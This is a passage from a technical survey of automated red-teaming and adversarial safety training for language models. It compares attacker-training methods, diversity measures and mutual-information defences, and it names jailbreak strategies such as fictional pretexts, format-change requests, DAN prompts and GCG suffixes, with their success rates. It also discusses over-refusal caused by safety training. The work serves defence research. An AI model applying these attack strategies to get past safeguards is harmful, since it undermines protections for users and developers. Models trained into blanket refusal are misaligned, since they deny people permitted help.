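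The overall figure is an average over six sets of attacks. Four come from the methods in the table, one from an attacker that saw five public examples, and one from an attacker fine-tuned on public prompts. The original targets already blocked about 98 per cent of the attacks in the last two sets, so those sets account for about 33 of the 39.59 points in the first row. Each method's copy is also tested on that method's own attacks, which favours all of the methods. On the four sets that neither GFlowNet method produced, the GFlowNet copy blocked 94.1 per cent of attacks and the Active Attacks copy 99.7 per cent, so Active Attacks still did better, but by a smaller margin.

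Even that comparison rests on few independent observations. On Gemma, the original target blocked 33.30 per cent of the PPO attacks, with a spread of 47.09 points. Three runs would give those numbers if the target blocked everything in one run and almost nothing in the other two. The prompts within each run were apparently so similar that they succeeded or failed together.

In the cross-attack test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against a target fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against a target fine-tuned on Active Attacks prompts. Yun and colleagues report the ratio of these figures as a gain of more than 400 times, but it depends almost entirely on how close the second figure is to zero. On Gemma, the same calculation gives about 40. The 31.28 per cent is also uncertain, with a spread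 of 25.52 points over three runs. The average over all four targets, 28 per cent with a spread of 4 points, is stronger evidence that the GFlowNet set left gaps. Both methods had the same number of queries to the target and judge, so a shorter search probably does not explain the gaps.

Yun and colleagues also used the attacks found against Qwen2.5-1.5B to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. Defence rates were between 97 and 100 per cent, compared with 56 to nearly 100 per cent after training on GFlowNet attacks.

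To measure variety, Yun and colleagues introduced a "categorical distance" based on the judge's 11 categories of harm, plus one for harmless prompts. Two prompts have a distance of one if their categories differ and zero if they match. If $p_k$ is the share of prompts in category $k$, the average distance is therefore close to

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

This measure is related to entropy but simpler, and it is zero when every prompt is in one category and 0.83 when six categories have equal shares. By this measure, Active Attacks produced clearly more varied prompts than the other methods, whose published examples mostly stay within a single category. However, the categories describe topics, so the measure does not capture variety in attack strategies.

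The prompts were at most 20 tokens long. Most are blunt questions with little of the disguise people use in jailbreaks, and some are harmless. One published success asks how doctors treat tetanus, which the judge put in its category for specialised advice. As in the earlier GFlowNet studies, the fine-tuning data contained no ordinary requests. Scores on general benchmarks held up, but they are weak evidence about over-refusal. Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned this way, blocked 100 per cent of the prompts in all six attack sets in every run, which could mean that the defence is very good or that the model refuses almost any short question.

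### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) updates the target continuously, whereas Active Attacks changes it four times during training. A single language model plays both attacker and target. As attacker, it rewrites requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It should disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look suspicious. As target, it earns reward for refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones, and the attacker earns the opposite. In each role the model reasons first, and the other role sees only the result. The training objective includes a KL penalty but no diversity reward.

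Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, every response is safe by the judge's standard. The target can always score zero by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be negative. No prompt can then draw a response with a negative score, because the attacker could switch to that prompt and make the average negative.

The proof assumes that the attacker can generate every prompt and that the judge makes no mistakes. It does not require the attacker's prompts to be varied. The target's response can depend on the prompt, so the target can be safe on all prompts at once. When it is, an attacker that always repeats the lowest-scoring prompt gains nothing by switching. Variety matters during training because the target learns only from the prompts it receives.

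The self-play attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse in their embeddings than attacks trained against a fixed target. The difference in strategy was larger. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with a fixed target used one tactic for 86.3 per cent of its prompts, while no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of the self-play prompts. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 with the fixed target and 4.6 with self-play.

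Liu and colleagues also found that the base model's perplexity on the attacks was 24.74 with self-play and 8.62 with a fixed target, or about 3.2 and 2.2 nats of surprise per token. They take the higher perplexity with self-play as a sign of new strategies, although awkward wording would also increase perplexity.

Training against a moving target was not enough by itself to make the attacks diverse. When the researchers removed the private reasoning, self-play produced less diverse attacks than any other method, including training against a fixed target. The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four collections of adversarial prompts against Qwen2.5-14B. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", consists of jailbreaks that people had shared online.

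| Training of the target | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 |
| Fixed set of attacks | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 4.7 | 30.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Both versions of self-play beat training on fixed attacks, but neither is consistently better. If the diversity ranking holds for this model, the attacker with the least varied attacks trained a target almost as robust as the one trained by the attacker with the most varied attacks. Attacks that target the model's current weaknesses may be valuable even when they are similar to one another.

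On other models, the narrower attacker did reduce compliance with harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 98.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful. After training, it complied with 93.6 per cent under the full method, which also trains on ordinary answers, and 52.8 per cent under the version without private reasoning.

The full method also helped against attacks that adapt to the target. PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 21.8 per cent. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. Self-play used only single prompts, so the target was not trained against multi-turn attacks.

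### Alternating updates in AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained two separate models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in a method they named AdvGRPO. GRPO generates several attacks for the same request and compares their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward of attack $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the group, the update is proportional to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

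Suppose seven of eight attacks use a familiar trick and succeed, while the eighth uses a new one and fails. Each success gets an advantage $A_i$ of 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, so the update strongly discourages the new trick. If the target has learned to block the familiar trick and only the eighth attack succeeds, the new trick gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the attacker can switch tricks quickly. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the update is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from this reward when the target blocks everything. AdvGRPO partly avoids this with a second reward for well-constructed prompts.

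A weak attacker would fail repeatedly from the start, so Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained it alone. They then trained the attacker and target in turn, ten steps at a time. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before training with the copy trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The first four columns show attack success rates in per cent, and the last two show the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the target answered.

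| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless: WildJailbreak | Harmless: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

The success rate on DAN fell by less than half, while the others fell by at least three-quarters. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a narrow range of training attacks may explain this weakness. The safer target also refused or otherwise failed to answer about 11 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from less than 1 per cent. Training against a smaller attacker produced a less robust target that refused fewer of these requests.

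To study the loss of diversity, three attackers were trained for 200 steps against a fixed target, GPT-4.1. The first had no extra entropy control. The second had an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each prompt, where an attack usually sets out its strategy. The bonus switched on when average token entropy fell below 2.0 nats, and it was stronger when the attacker was doing badly. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which rescales updates to balance tokens that raise entropy against those that lower it.

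| Measure | No control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 83.9 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised token entropy by more than half, but it raised mean distance only from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the success rate by about ten points. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.10 to 0.15 made the attacker write incoherent text. OPEFO had little to correct because the updates it rescaled were already close to balanced.

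Without the bonus, the attacker almost always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With it, the attacker also used documentaries, training courses and consultancy work as pretexts. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard these as surface variations on one strategy, placing the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting, though a finer classification would count some as different strategies. Under either classification, the bonus increased the entropy of the wording, $H(X\mid Z)$, much more than the entropy of the choice of strategy, $H(Z)$.

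GPT-4.1 did not change during these runs, so the runs don't show how an entropy bonus would work against a target that keeps learning. The numbers also don't measure how much diversity the attackers lost while the target was learning.

### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava measured that loss directly, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 attacker and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the target. The attacker earned one point for success and nothing otherwise, with no diversity reward. Let $d_b(u)$ be the mean cosine distance between attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ updates. Attack Diversity Retention is

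$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. Tava counted diversity as reduced only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. The study measured success against the original target to separate the attacker's progress from the target's.

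Each cell of the table gives the retained diversity, followed by the gain in first-attempt success in percentage points.

| Run | After 8 attacker updates | After 16 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108%; +38 | 67%; +88 | 63%; +81 |
| 2 | 84%; +4 | 77%; +38 | 61%; +58 |
| 3 | 79%; +35 | 79%; +58 | 63%; +77 |

All three runs met the criterion only at the end. Diversity fell unevenly. In the first run, it rose to 141 per cent of its starting value after one update and stayed above 100 per cent for eight updates. In the second, it reached 166 per cent after two updates. A researcher who ran only a short experiment could therefore have concluded that training makes attacks more varied. Diversity in the first run later recovered from 66 to 83 per cent within two updates before falling again.

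The attackers also changed strategy as their range of attacks narrowed. In the first three batches of training attacks, 53 per cent of the successful ones were requests for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and 14 per cent used fiction or hypothetical scenarios. In the last three batches, format requests fell to 16 per cent and fiction or hypothetical scenarios rose to 63 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also settled on fiction, against a different target. Both studies trained their attackers from Qwen2.5-14B, so the preference may come partly from that model.

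Tava chose when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic. Longer prompts also account for part of the measured decline. More importantly, Tava did not run a comparison with a fixed target. The attackers kept 61 to 63 per cent of their diversity against a learning target, but they might have kept less against a fixed one.

### Whether a moving target can replace an entropy term

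An entropy term spreads the attacker's prompts over several families at once. A target that keeps learning instead produces variety over time, because the best family changes and an attacker with a weak KL penalty may just switch to the new one.

In the three-family example at $\beta=0.01$, the optimal attacker uses family A almost exclusively. If safety fine-tuning lowers A's reward from 1.0 to 0.95, the attacker still uses A for 99.3 per cent of its prompts, because B's reward is only 0.9. If A's reward drops to 0.85, the attacker uses B for 99.3 per cent. It mixes the two only when their rewards are nearly equal. The attacker may therefore cover both families over the course of training without producing a diverse set of prompts at any point. The defender benefits from both only if the target retains what it learned about the first.

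The example also suggests why the size of each target update matters. In Tava's runs, the target trained on at most 64 successful attacks per round, while a single batch of training attacks contained up to 889 successes. The median success rate against the current target rose from about 4 per cent to 40 per cent over the runs. The attackers were never forced to abandon a working strategy, so the runs are a weak test of what a faster-learning target could do. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the target on the whole pool each time and then reset the attacker, which puts much more pressure on the attacker to change strategy and makes it much more able to do so.

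The main version of Active Attacks still used the GFlowNet objective, which rewards entropy, so the comparison with an ordinary GFlowNet shows that a moving target improves on the entropy reward alone. Yun and colleagues also applied the procedure to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty reward, and report that each produced a stronger attacker than its fixed-target version. These comparisons leave open whether REINFORCE with a moving target can match a GFlowNet trained the same way.

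Liu and colleagues come closest to showing that a learning target can replace a diversity reward. Their attacker had no such reward, yet training against a learning target more than doubled its effective number of tactics. But the attacker still had a KL penalty, started from a varied list of requests and needed private reasoning to stay diverse. A direct test would train four attackers with the same starting model and budget, against a fixed and a learning target, each with and without an entropy term. None of these studies ran all four. Until someone does, developers have little reason to choose between a learning target and a diversity objective, since Active Attacks combined them with about 6 per cent more training time.

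## Mutual information between prompts, responses and attack success (2020–2025)

An entropy bonus and a target that is still being trained both push an attacker towards new prompts, but neither measures whether those prompts affect the target differently from the old ones. Mutual information could, because it measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. So far researchers have applied it to other pairs of variables, mainly for defence and measurement. InfoBERT (2020) limits how much information a classifier's internal representations retain about its input. IBProtector (2024) filters a prompt before it reaches the target model. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate how much a model's output reveals about whether an attack succeeds, but do not train a defence.

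No published attacker appears to have been trained to maximise the mutual information between its prompts and the target's responses. This objective would not reward paraphrases that do not change the response, but it would also fail to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones.

### Estimating mutual information

To estimate mutual information for whole prompts and responses, researchers train a small network, called a critic, on samples. The critic gives a score $f(x,y)$ to a pair. It learns to give high scores to matched pairs, such as a prompt and its own response, and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. Three common estimators turn these scores into a lower bound on the mutual information:

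$$I_{\text{MINE}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}]$$

$$I_{\text{NWJ}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f]-\tfrac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}]$$

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}\right]$$

MINE stands for mutual information neural estimation, and NWJ for its inventors, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. For the same critic, the MINE bound is at least as tight as the NWJ bound, but small batches tend to push the MINE estimate too high. InfoNCE compares each matched pair with the others in a batch of $K$, so it cannot exceed $\log K$. With a batch of 32, the limit is 5 bits, so InfoNCE could not distinguish an attacker with 32 distinct attacks from one with 1,000.

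A lower bound is suitable for raising mutual information because the true value must be at least as high. Reducing mutual information requires an upper bound, because a lower-bound estimate also falls when the critic gets worse.

### InfoBERT and the information bottleneck

BERT and RoBERTa, language models released in 2018 and 2019, were mostly used to classify text. Attacks on them swapped a few words so that the classifier changed its label, although a person would not. To make these classifiers more robust, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, used the information bottleneck, an older principle that a representation should keep what predicts the answer and discard the rest. If $X$ is the input, $T$ its representation and $Y$ the correct label, the objective is

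$$\max\; I(Y;T)-\beta I(X;T)$$

For $I(Y;T)$ they used the lower bound $H(Y)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(y\mid t)]$, where $q$ is the classifier. Since $H(Y)$ is fixed, raising this bound is the same as ordinary training. For $I(X;T)$ they needed an upper bound:

$$I(X;T)\le\mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}[\log p(t\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(t)}[\log p(t\mid x)]$$

This compares how likely a representation is given its own sentence with how likely it is given a random one. Whole sentences have too many dimensions for the calculation, so InfoBERT applies the penalty word by word. It also adds a term that ties the representation $Z$ of the whole sentence to a selected set $S$ of its $n$ words:

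$$\max\;\Big[I(Y;T)+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}I(T_i;Z)-\beta n\sum_{i}I(X_i;T_i)\Big]$$

To choose $S$, the method measures how much the classifier's loss changes when each word's vector changes slightly. It leaves out the most sensitive words, which an attacker would exploit, and the least sensitive, which carry little meaning. It estimates $I(T_i;Z)$ with InfoNCE.

Wang, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between $I(Y;T)$ on ordinary inputs and on attacked ones. The bound is a constant plus terms that shrink as $I(X_i;T_i)$ falls on both kinds of input. It is probably too loose to be useful, because some terms contain the number of possible representations raised to the power of three-quarters. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that factor is about 3,300, while the gap for a three-way label cannot exceed 1.1 nats.

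The proof also assumes that each word always gets the same vector. As long as different words have different vectors, $I(X_i;T_i)$ equals the entropy of the word, so training cannot lower it. Any benefit must come from how the approximate penalty changes the vectors.

The experiments used natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers ran TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, against ordinary models and then tested InfoBERT on the resulting sentences. The table gives percentage accuracy on one of the datasets.

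| Model tested | Model used to build the attacks | Ordinary fine-tuning | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 44.9 | 45.4 |

InfoBERT's gains are large only on attacks built with the same type of model as the one being tested. These attacks give InfoBERT an advantage because their sentences were chosen to fool the ordinary version of the model, with no new search against InfoBERT. On attacks built with the other model, the gains were three points and half a point.

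InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 33.2 to 36.2 per cent on a separate set of examples that people had written to fool these models, where guessing would score about 33 per cent. When the researchers added some of these examples to the training data, adversarial training alone scored 56.2 per cent and adversarial training with InfoBERT scored 58.3 per cent. Adding the examples therefore raised accuracy much more than the information penalty did.

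### IBProtector, a filter in front of the target

*Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) applied the same principle to jailbreaks. Its system, IBProtector, places a small language model, the extractor, in front of the target model. The extractor gives each prompt token $t$ a probability $\pi_t$ of being kept. A mask based on these probabilities replaces the tokens that are not kept with full stops, and the target reads the result. If the mask removes a nonsensical suffix or a role-play setting, the remaining prompt is closer to a plain harmful request, which the target can already refuse.

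Let $X$ be the prompt, $X_{\text{sub}}$ the part that survives and $Y$ the expected response, which is a refusal for an attack and an ordinary answer for a harmless prompt. The aim is

$$\min\;\alpha I(X;X_{\text{sub}})+H(Y\mid X_{\text{sub}})$$

In training, the second term becomes the usual loss for predicting $Y$ from the masked prompt, plus a KL penalty that keeps the target's predictions close to those it makes from the full prompt. A smaller term discourages masks that break the text into fragments. For the first term, Liu, Wang and colleagues use a KL divergence between the mask and a random one that keeps each token with probability $r$:

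$$\mathcal{L}_M=\sum_t\left[\pi_t\log\frac{\pi_t}{r}+(1-\pi_t)\log\frac{1-\pi_t}{1-r}\right]$$

With $r$ set to 0.5, a token adds nothing to the loss if the extractor keeps it half the time, and 0.69 nats if the extractor always keeps or always drops it. A mask that deletes half of every prompt at random therefore has no penalty, although half the text reaches the target. The loss limits how much the mask depends on the prompt, which is not quite the same as limiting how much information about the prompt reaches the target.

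Like adversarial training, the method learns from attacks paired with refusals, but the attacks are fixed in advance and only the extractor is trained. A developer can therefore add the filter without retraining the target. An extractor trained with one target also reduced successful attacks on others, including GPT-4. However, the filter cannot help with a harmful request that the target would answer even without a jailbreak.

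The researchers trained the extractor on attacks from PAIR and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which appends a suffix found by numerical search. They also tested it on attacks from AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM, which were absent from training. The table shows attack success rates in per cent against Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Semantic Smooth is a defence that rewrites prompts at random.

| Defence | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: unseen methods | Llama 2: PAIR | Llama 2: GCG | Llama 2: unseen methods |
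|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 82.5 | 88.6 | 67.5 | 27.5 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning the target | 62.5 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Semantic Smooth | 20.0 | 1.7 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| IBProtector | 19.2 | 1.7 | 18.9 | 16.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

IBProtector did at least as well as the alternatives in every column, and it also protected against the unseen attacks. However, its lead over fine-tuning was smaller on those attacks than on PAIR, and they were existing prompts that did not adapt to the filter.

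When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model for up to 20 rounds, it succeeded on 52 per cent of 50 requests with Vicuna and 36 per cent with Llama 2. Without a defence, the rates were 92 and 52 per cent. The filter made attacks slower and less reliable, but the difference on Llama 2 was only eight requests. PAIR was not designed to exploit the extractor, so an attack designed to do so might succeed more often.

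The filter seems to have little effect on harmless prompts. The two targets answered only three or four fewer of 230 trivia questions with the filter than without it. But trivia questions look nothing like jailbreaks, so this is an easy test of over-refusal. Lowering $r$, which makes the mask remove more text, reduced both successful attacks and answers to harmless questions.

### Bits leaked per query

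Kaneko and Baldwin use mutual information to estimate how many queries an attack needs. Let $T$ be whether the attack succeeds, and let $Z$ be everything a model reveals in reply to one query. This always includes the answer, and some services also show the model's reasoning or the probabilities of its tokens. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$, the claimed minimum number of queries is

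$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon)\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the numerator is about 6.64 bits. A model that leaks 0.01 bits per query would then withstand at least 664 queries, and one that leaks 0.1 bits at least 66. The bound is less sensitive to $\varepsilon$ than to leakage, since halving $\varepsilon$ adds only one bit to the numerator, or 100 queries at the lower leakage rate.

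The formula was tested on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The experiments covered jailbreaks, attacks that extract a hidden system prompt, and attacks that recover text a model has been trained to forget. GCG and PAIR adapted to the model's replies, while a third method only paraphrased its starting prompts. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated $I(Z;T)$ by training RoBERTa-based critics with MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE and taking the highest of the three values. They found that attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about 100, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. Making the model's output less random lowered the leakage and raised the number of queries attackers needed.

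If the number of queries is inversely proportional to leakage, a log-log plot of the two should have a slope of −1. Average slopes for the adaptive attacks were between −1.03 and −0.97 for all seven models. Those for paraphrasing ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, presumably because paraphrasing does not use information from the replies. Kaneko and Baldwin state that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1. Their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, but one value that low is unsurprising among so many regressions.

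The inverse relationship has better support than the minimum itself. Success is a yes-or-no variable, so its entropy is at most one bit. If a single reply reveals it completely, one query is enough to know the outcome, yet the formula asks for 6.6. The error comes in a step after Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of guessing a variable wrongly to the information available about it. If success and failure are equally likely, and the rest of the argument holds, the inequality gives

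$$N\ge\frac{1-h(\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the numerator is 0.92 bits, so the minimum is 92 queries at 0.01 bits and 10 at 0.1 bits. The figures of 664 and 66 are therefore not proven minimums for jailbreaks. The original formula makes more sense for a hidden system prompt, because an attacker has to distinguish among a huge number of possible texts.

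Knowing whether an attack worked is also different from finding one that works. A person who reads a refusal knows at once that the prompt failed, but still has no working prompt. The formula gives the number of queries needed to infer $T$, and the evidence linking this to the number needed for a successful jailbreak comes from the experiments.

The estimators add a further risk to setting query limits this way. Kaneko and Baldwin describe their estimate of leakage as conservative because each estimator gives a lower bound. But leakage is in the denominator, so underestimating it overstates the number of queries an attack needs. A developer who relied on that number could allow more queries than is safe.

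### Rewarding prompts that draw different responses

Now let $X$ be the attacker's prompt and $Y$ the target's response. Their mutual information is

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

The mutual information between prompts $X$ and responses $Y$ is high when the prompts are varied and each response can be traced to the prompt that produced it. Entropy bonuses tend to give a higher score to 1,024 paraphrases of one attack than to four different attacks, and using mutual information would correct this. If the paraphrases all produce the same response, $H(X\mid Y)$ equals $H(X)$ and the mutual information is zero, while four equally likely prompts that each produce a different response give 2 bits.

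The mutual information between prompts $X$ and responses $Y$ also equals $H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, so unlike a plain reward for varied responses, it subtracts the variation that comes from repeating one prompt. Hong and colleagues trained an attacker with such a plain reward, which it could earn by repeating essentially one question.

To use it as a reward, a researcher could train a second model $q(x\mid y)$ to guess the prompt from the response. For any such model,

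$$I(X;Y)\ge H(X)+\mathbb{E}[\log q(x\mid y)]$$

The two sides differ by an average KL divergence, which cannot be negative, between the true distribution of prompts given a response and the guessed distribution $q(x\mid y)$. The reward for a prompt $x$ from attacker $\pi$ would then be $-\log\pi(x)+\log q(x\mid y)$. The first term is the entropy bonus that Hong and colleagues used. The second lowers the reward when another prompt could easily have produced the same response.

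This kind of reward has a precedent in skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns varied behaviours without an external reward. *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018) gives the agent a code $z$ and rewards it for behaving in a way that reveals the code. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, brought the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. They add one of five strategy numbers to each problem $x$ and reward a solution $\tau$ by

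$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid x,z)}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'=1}^{5}p(\tau\mid x,z')}$$

which is high if the solution is much more likely under its own number than under the average of all five. They compute this exactly by running the model with each number, so they need no critic.

In a small arithmetic task, training on correct answers alone gave a success rate of 79.3 per cent, whether the model had one attempt or five. With the added reward, the success rate fell to 39.0 per cent for one attempt but rose to 89.7 per cent for at least one success in five. A defender might accept a similar trade-off, because covering many attacks in the training set matters more than the attacker's success rate per prompt.

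Results on school mathematics problems were mixed. This table shows the percentage-point change in the five-attempt success rate from the original model.

| Model | Correct answers only | With the mutual information reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

The difference for Llama is four problems out of 500. Shah and colleagues left out runs in which training failed or the mutual information stayed near zero. Their reward works on tokens, so a model can earn it as easily by changing its wording as by changing its method. They tried a version that compares meaning through embeddings, but it gave no significant improvement.

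The closest existing attacker seems to be *Atoxia* (2024). It receives a harmful answer $y^*$ chosen in advance and writes a prompt and the opening words of a reply. Its reward is the probability that the target then continues with $y^*$. Mutual information would instead average the quantity

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the response averaged over all the attacker's prompts. For one fixed answer, both measures rank prompts in the same order at any given moment. But if an attacker repeats a single prompt, $p(y)$ rises to equal $p(y\mid x)$ and the quantity falls to zero, while the reward in *Atoxia* stays as high as before. That reward therefore has no built-in pressure towards variety, which has to come from the list of chosen answers.

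### Why an attacker also needs a reward for harm

Mutual information depends only on whether a response can be told apart from the others, not on what it contains. The next table is for an attacker that uses two prompts equally often.

| Prompts and responses | $H(X)$ (bits) | $H(X\mid Y)$ (bits) | $I(X;Y)$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmless questions, two different answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two attacks, two different harmful responses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
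| Two attacks, the same refusal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two attacks, the same harmful response | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker trained only to maximize the mutual information between prompts and responses could get a perfect score by asking general knowledge questions. Adding the judge's score to the objective fixes this only if the two terms are weighted correctly. Suppose the objective is the average judge's score, between 0 and 1, plus $\lambda$ times the mutual information in bits. An attacker with 1,024 harmless questions that all have different answers scores $10\lambda$, while one that repeats a single successful jailbreak scores 1. The harmless attacker therefore scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.1. It would be safer to give the information reward only for prompts that succeed, much as Dai and colleagues cap their surprise bonus at a fraction of the original reward.

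The last row of the table is a more serious problem for jailbreaks, because mutual information increases with the variety of the target's responses, while a defender mostly wants variety in the methods of attack. If a role-play prompt and a translation prompt both draw the same harmful instructions, the difference between them adds nothing to the mutual information, even though a defender needs to know about both. Conversely, one template applied to 1,024 harmful topics could score 10 bits, because every topic has its own answer.

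Holding the topic fixed would remove the reward for changing topics, but would also leave little difference between the responses. It may be better to use the mutual information between a strategy code and the prompt, as in UpSkill, and add a judge's reward for success. Sampling the codes evenly would keep all of them in use. The attacker could still mark each code with a trivial change of wording, so the method would need an independent check that the strategies differ in more than wording.

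### Limiting what the target's responses reveal

A defender might instead train the target to minimise $I(X;Y)$, so that an attacker gets the same response whatever the prompt. The minimum is zero, which the target reaches exactly when its responses do not depend on the prompt. Giving every attack the same refusal achieves this, but if training also includes harmless prompts, the same solution refuses those too. Giving every user the same harmful paragraph would also reduce $I(X;Y)$ to zero, so minimising it encourages over-refusal without guaranteeing safety.

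Minimising the mutual information between prompts and responses would penalise good refusals. A refusal that explains which part of a request the target model cannot help with, or offers a safe alternative, reveals more about the prompt than a stock refusal does.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, identify a related problem when they analyse what a person can infer from a model's responses. They start from the person's beliefs about the answer to a harmful question, and measure how far the responses change them. Ordinary mutual information counts every change, while their measure counts only increased belief in impermissible answers. Let $p(a)$ be the person's initial belief in answer $a$, $p(a\mid h)$ the belief after the exchange $h$, and $A$ the set of impermissible answers. The leakage is then the average over exchanges of

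$$\sum_{a\in A}p(a\mid h)\log\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose a person considers four answers equally likely and only one of them is harmful. A response that makes the person certain of a harmless answer changes their beliefs by 2 bits, so a strict limit on mutual information would count it as a failure of the defence, even though the sum above is zero. If the response makes them certain of the harmful answer instead, both measures give 2 bits.

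Even a limit on harmful information alone can make a model much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a mechanism that gives the model's real response with probability $t$ and an empty or otherwise safe one the rest of the time. To keep average leakage below a limit $\varepsilon$, it sets $t$ to $\varepsilon$ divided by the most that any query could leak. If the worst query could leak 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, users get a real response only 5 per cent of the time, and the model's expected usefulness falls in proportion. If that limit is spread over ten independent queries, each gets a real response only 0.5 per cent of the time.

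This mechanism is deliberately crude and does not distinguish between harmless and harmful prompts. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the usefulness of any mechanism that keeps harmful leakage below $\varepsilon$. Usefulness can stay high only if legitimate users and attackers want to learn sufficiently different things, or if the responses steer attackers towards harmless conclusions.

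In adversarial training, developers can separate the two kinds of prompt directly. The target's objective in AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacks}}[1-\mathcal{A}]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\mathcal{H}]$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ scores the attack's success and $\mathcal{H}$ the target's response to a harmless request. A uniform refusal does well on the first term and badly on the second, so the target has a reason to tell the two kinds of request apart. A mutual information penalty applied only to attacks could be added to this objective, but it would mostly make refusals more alike, which the first term does not require and users would not necessarily want.

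## Giving the hardest attacks more weight in training (2026)

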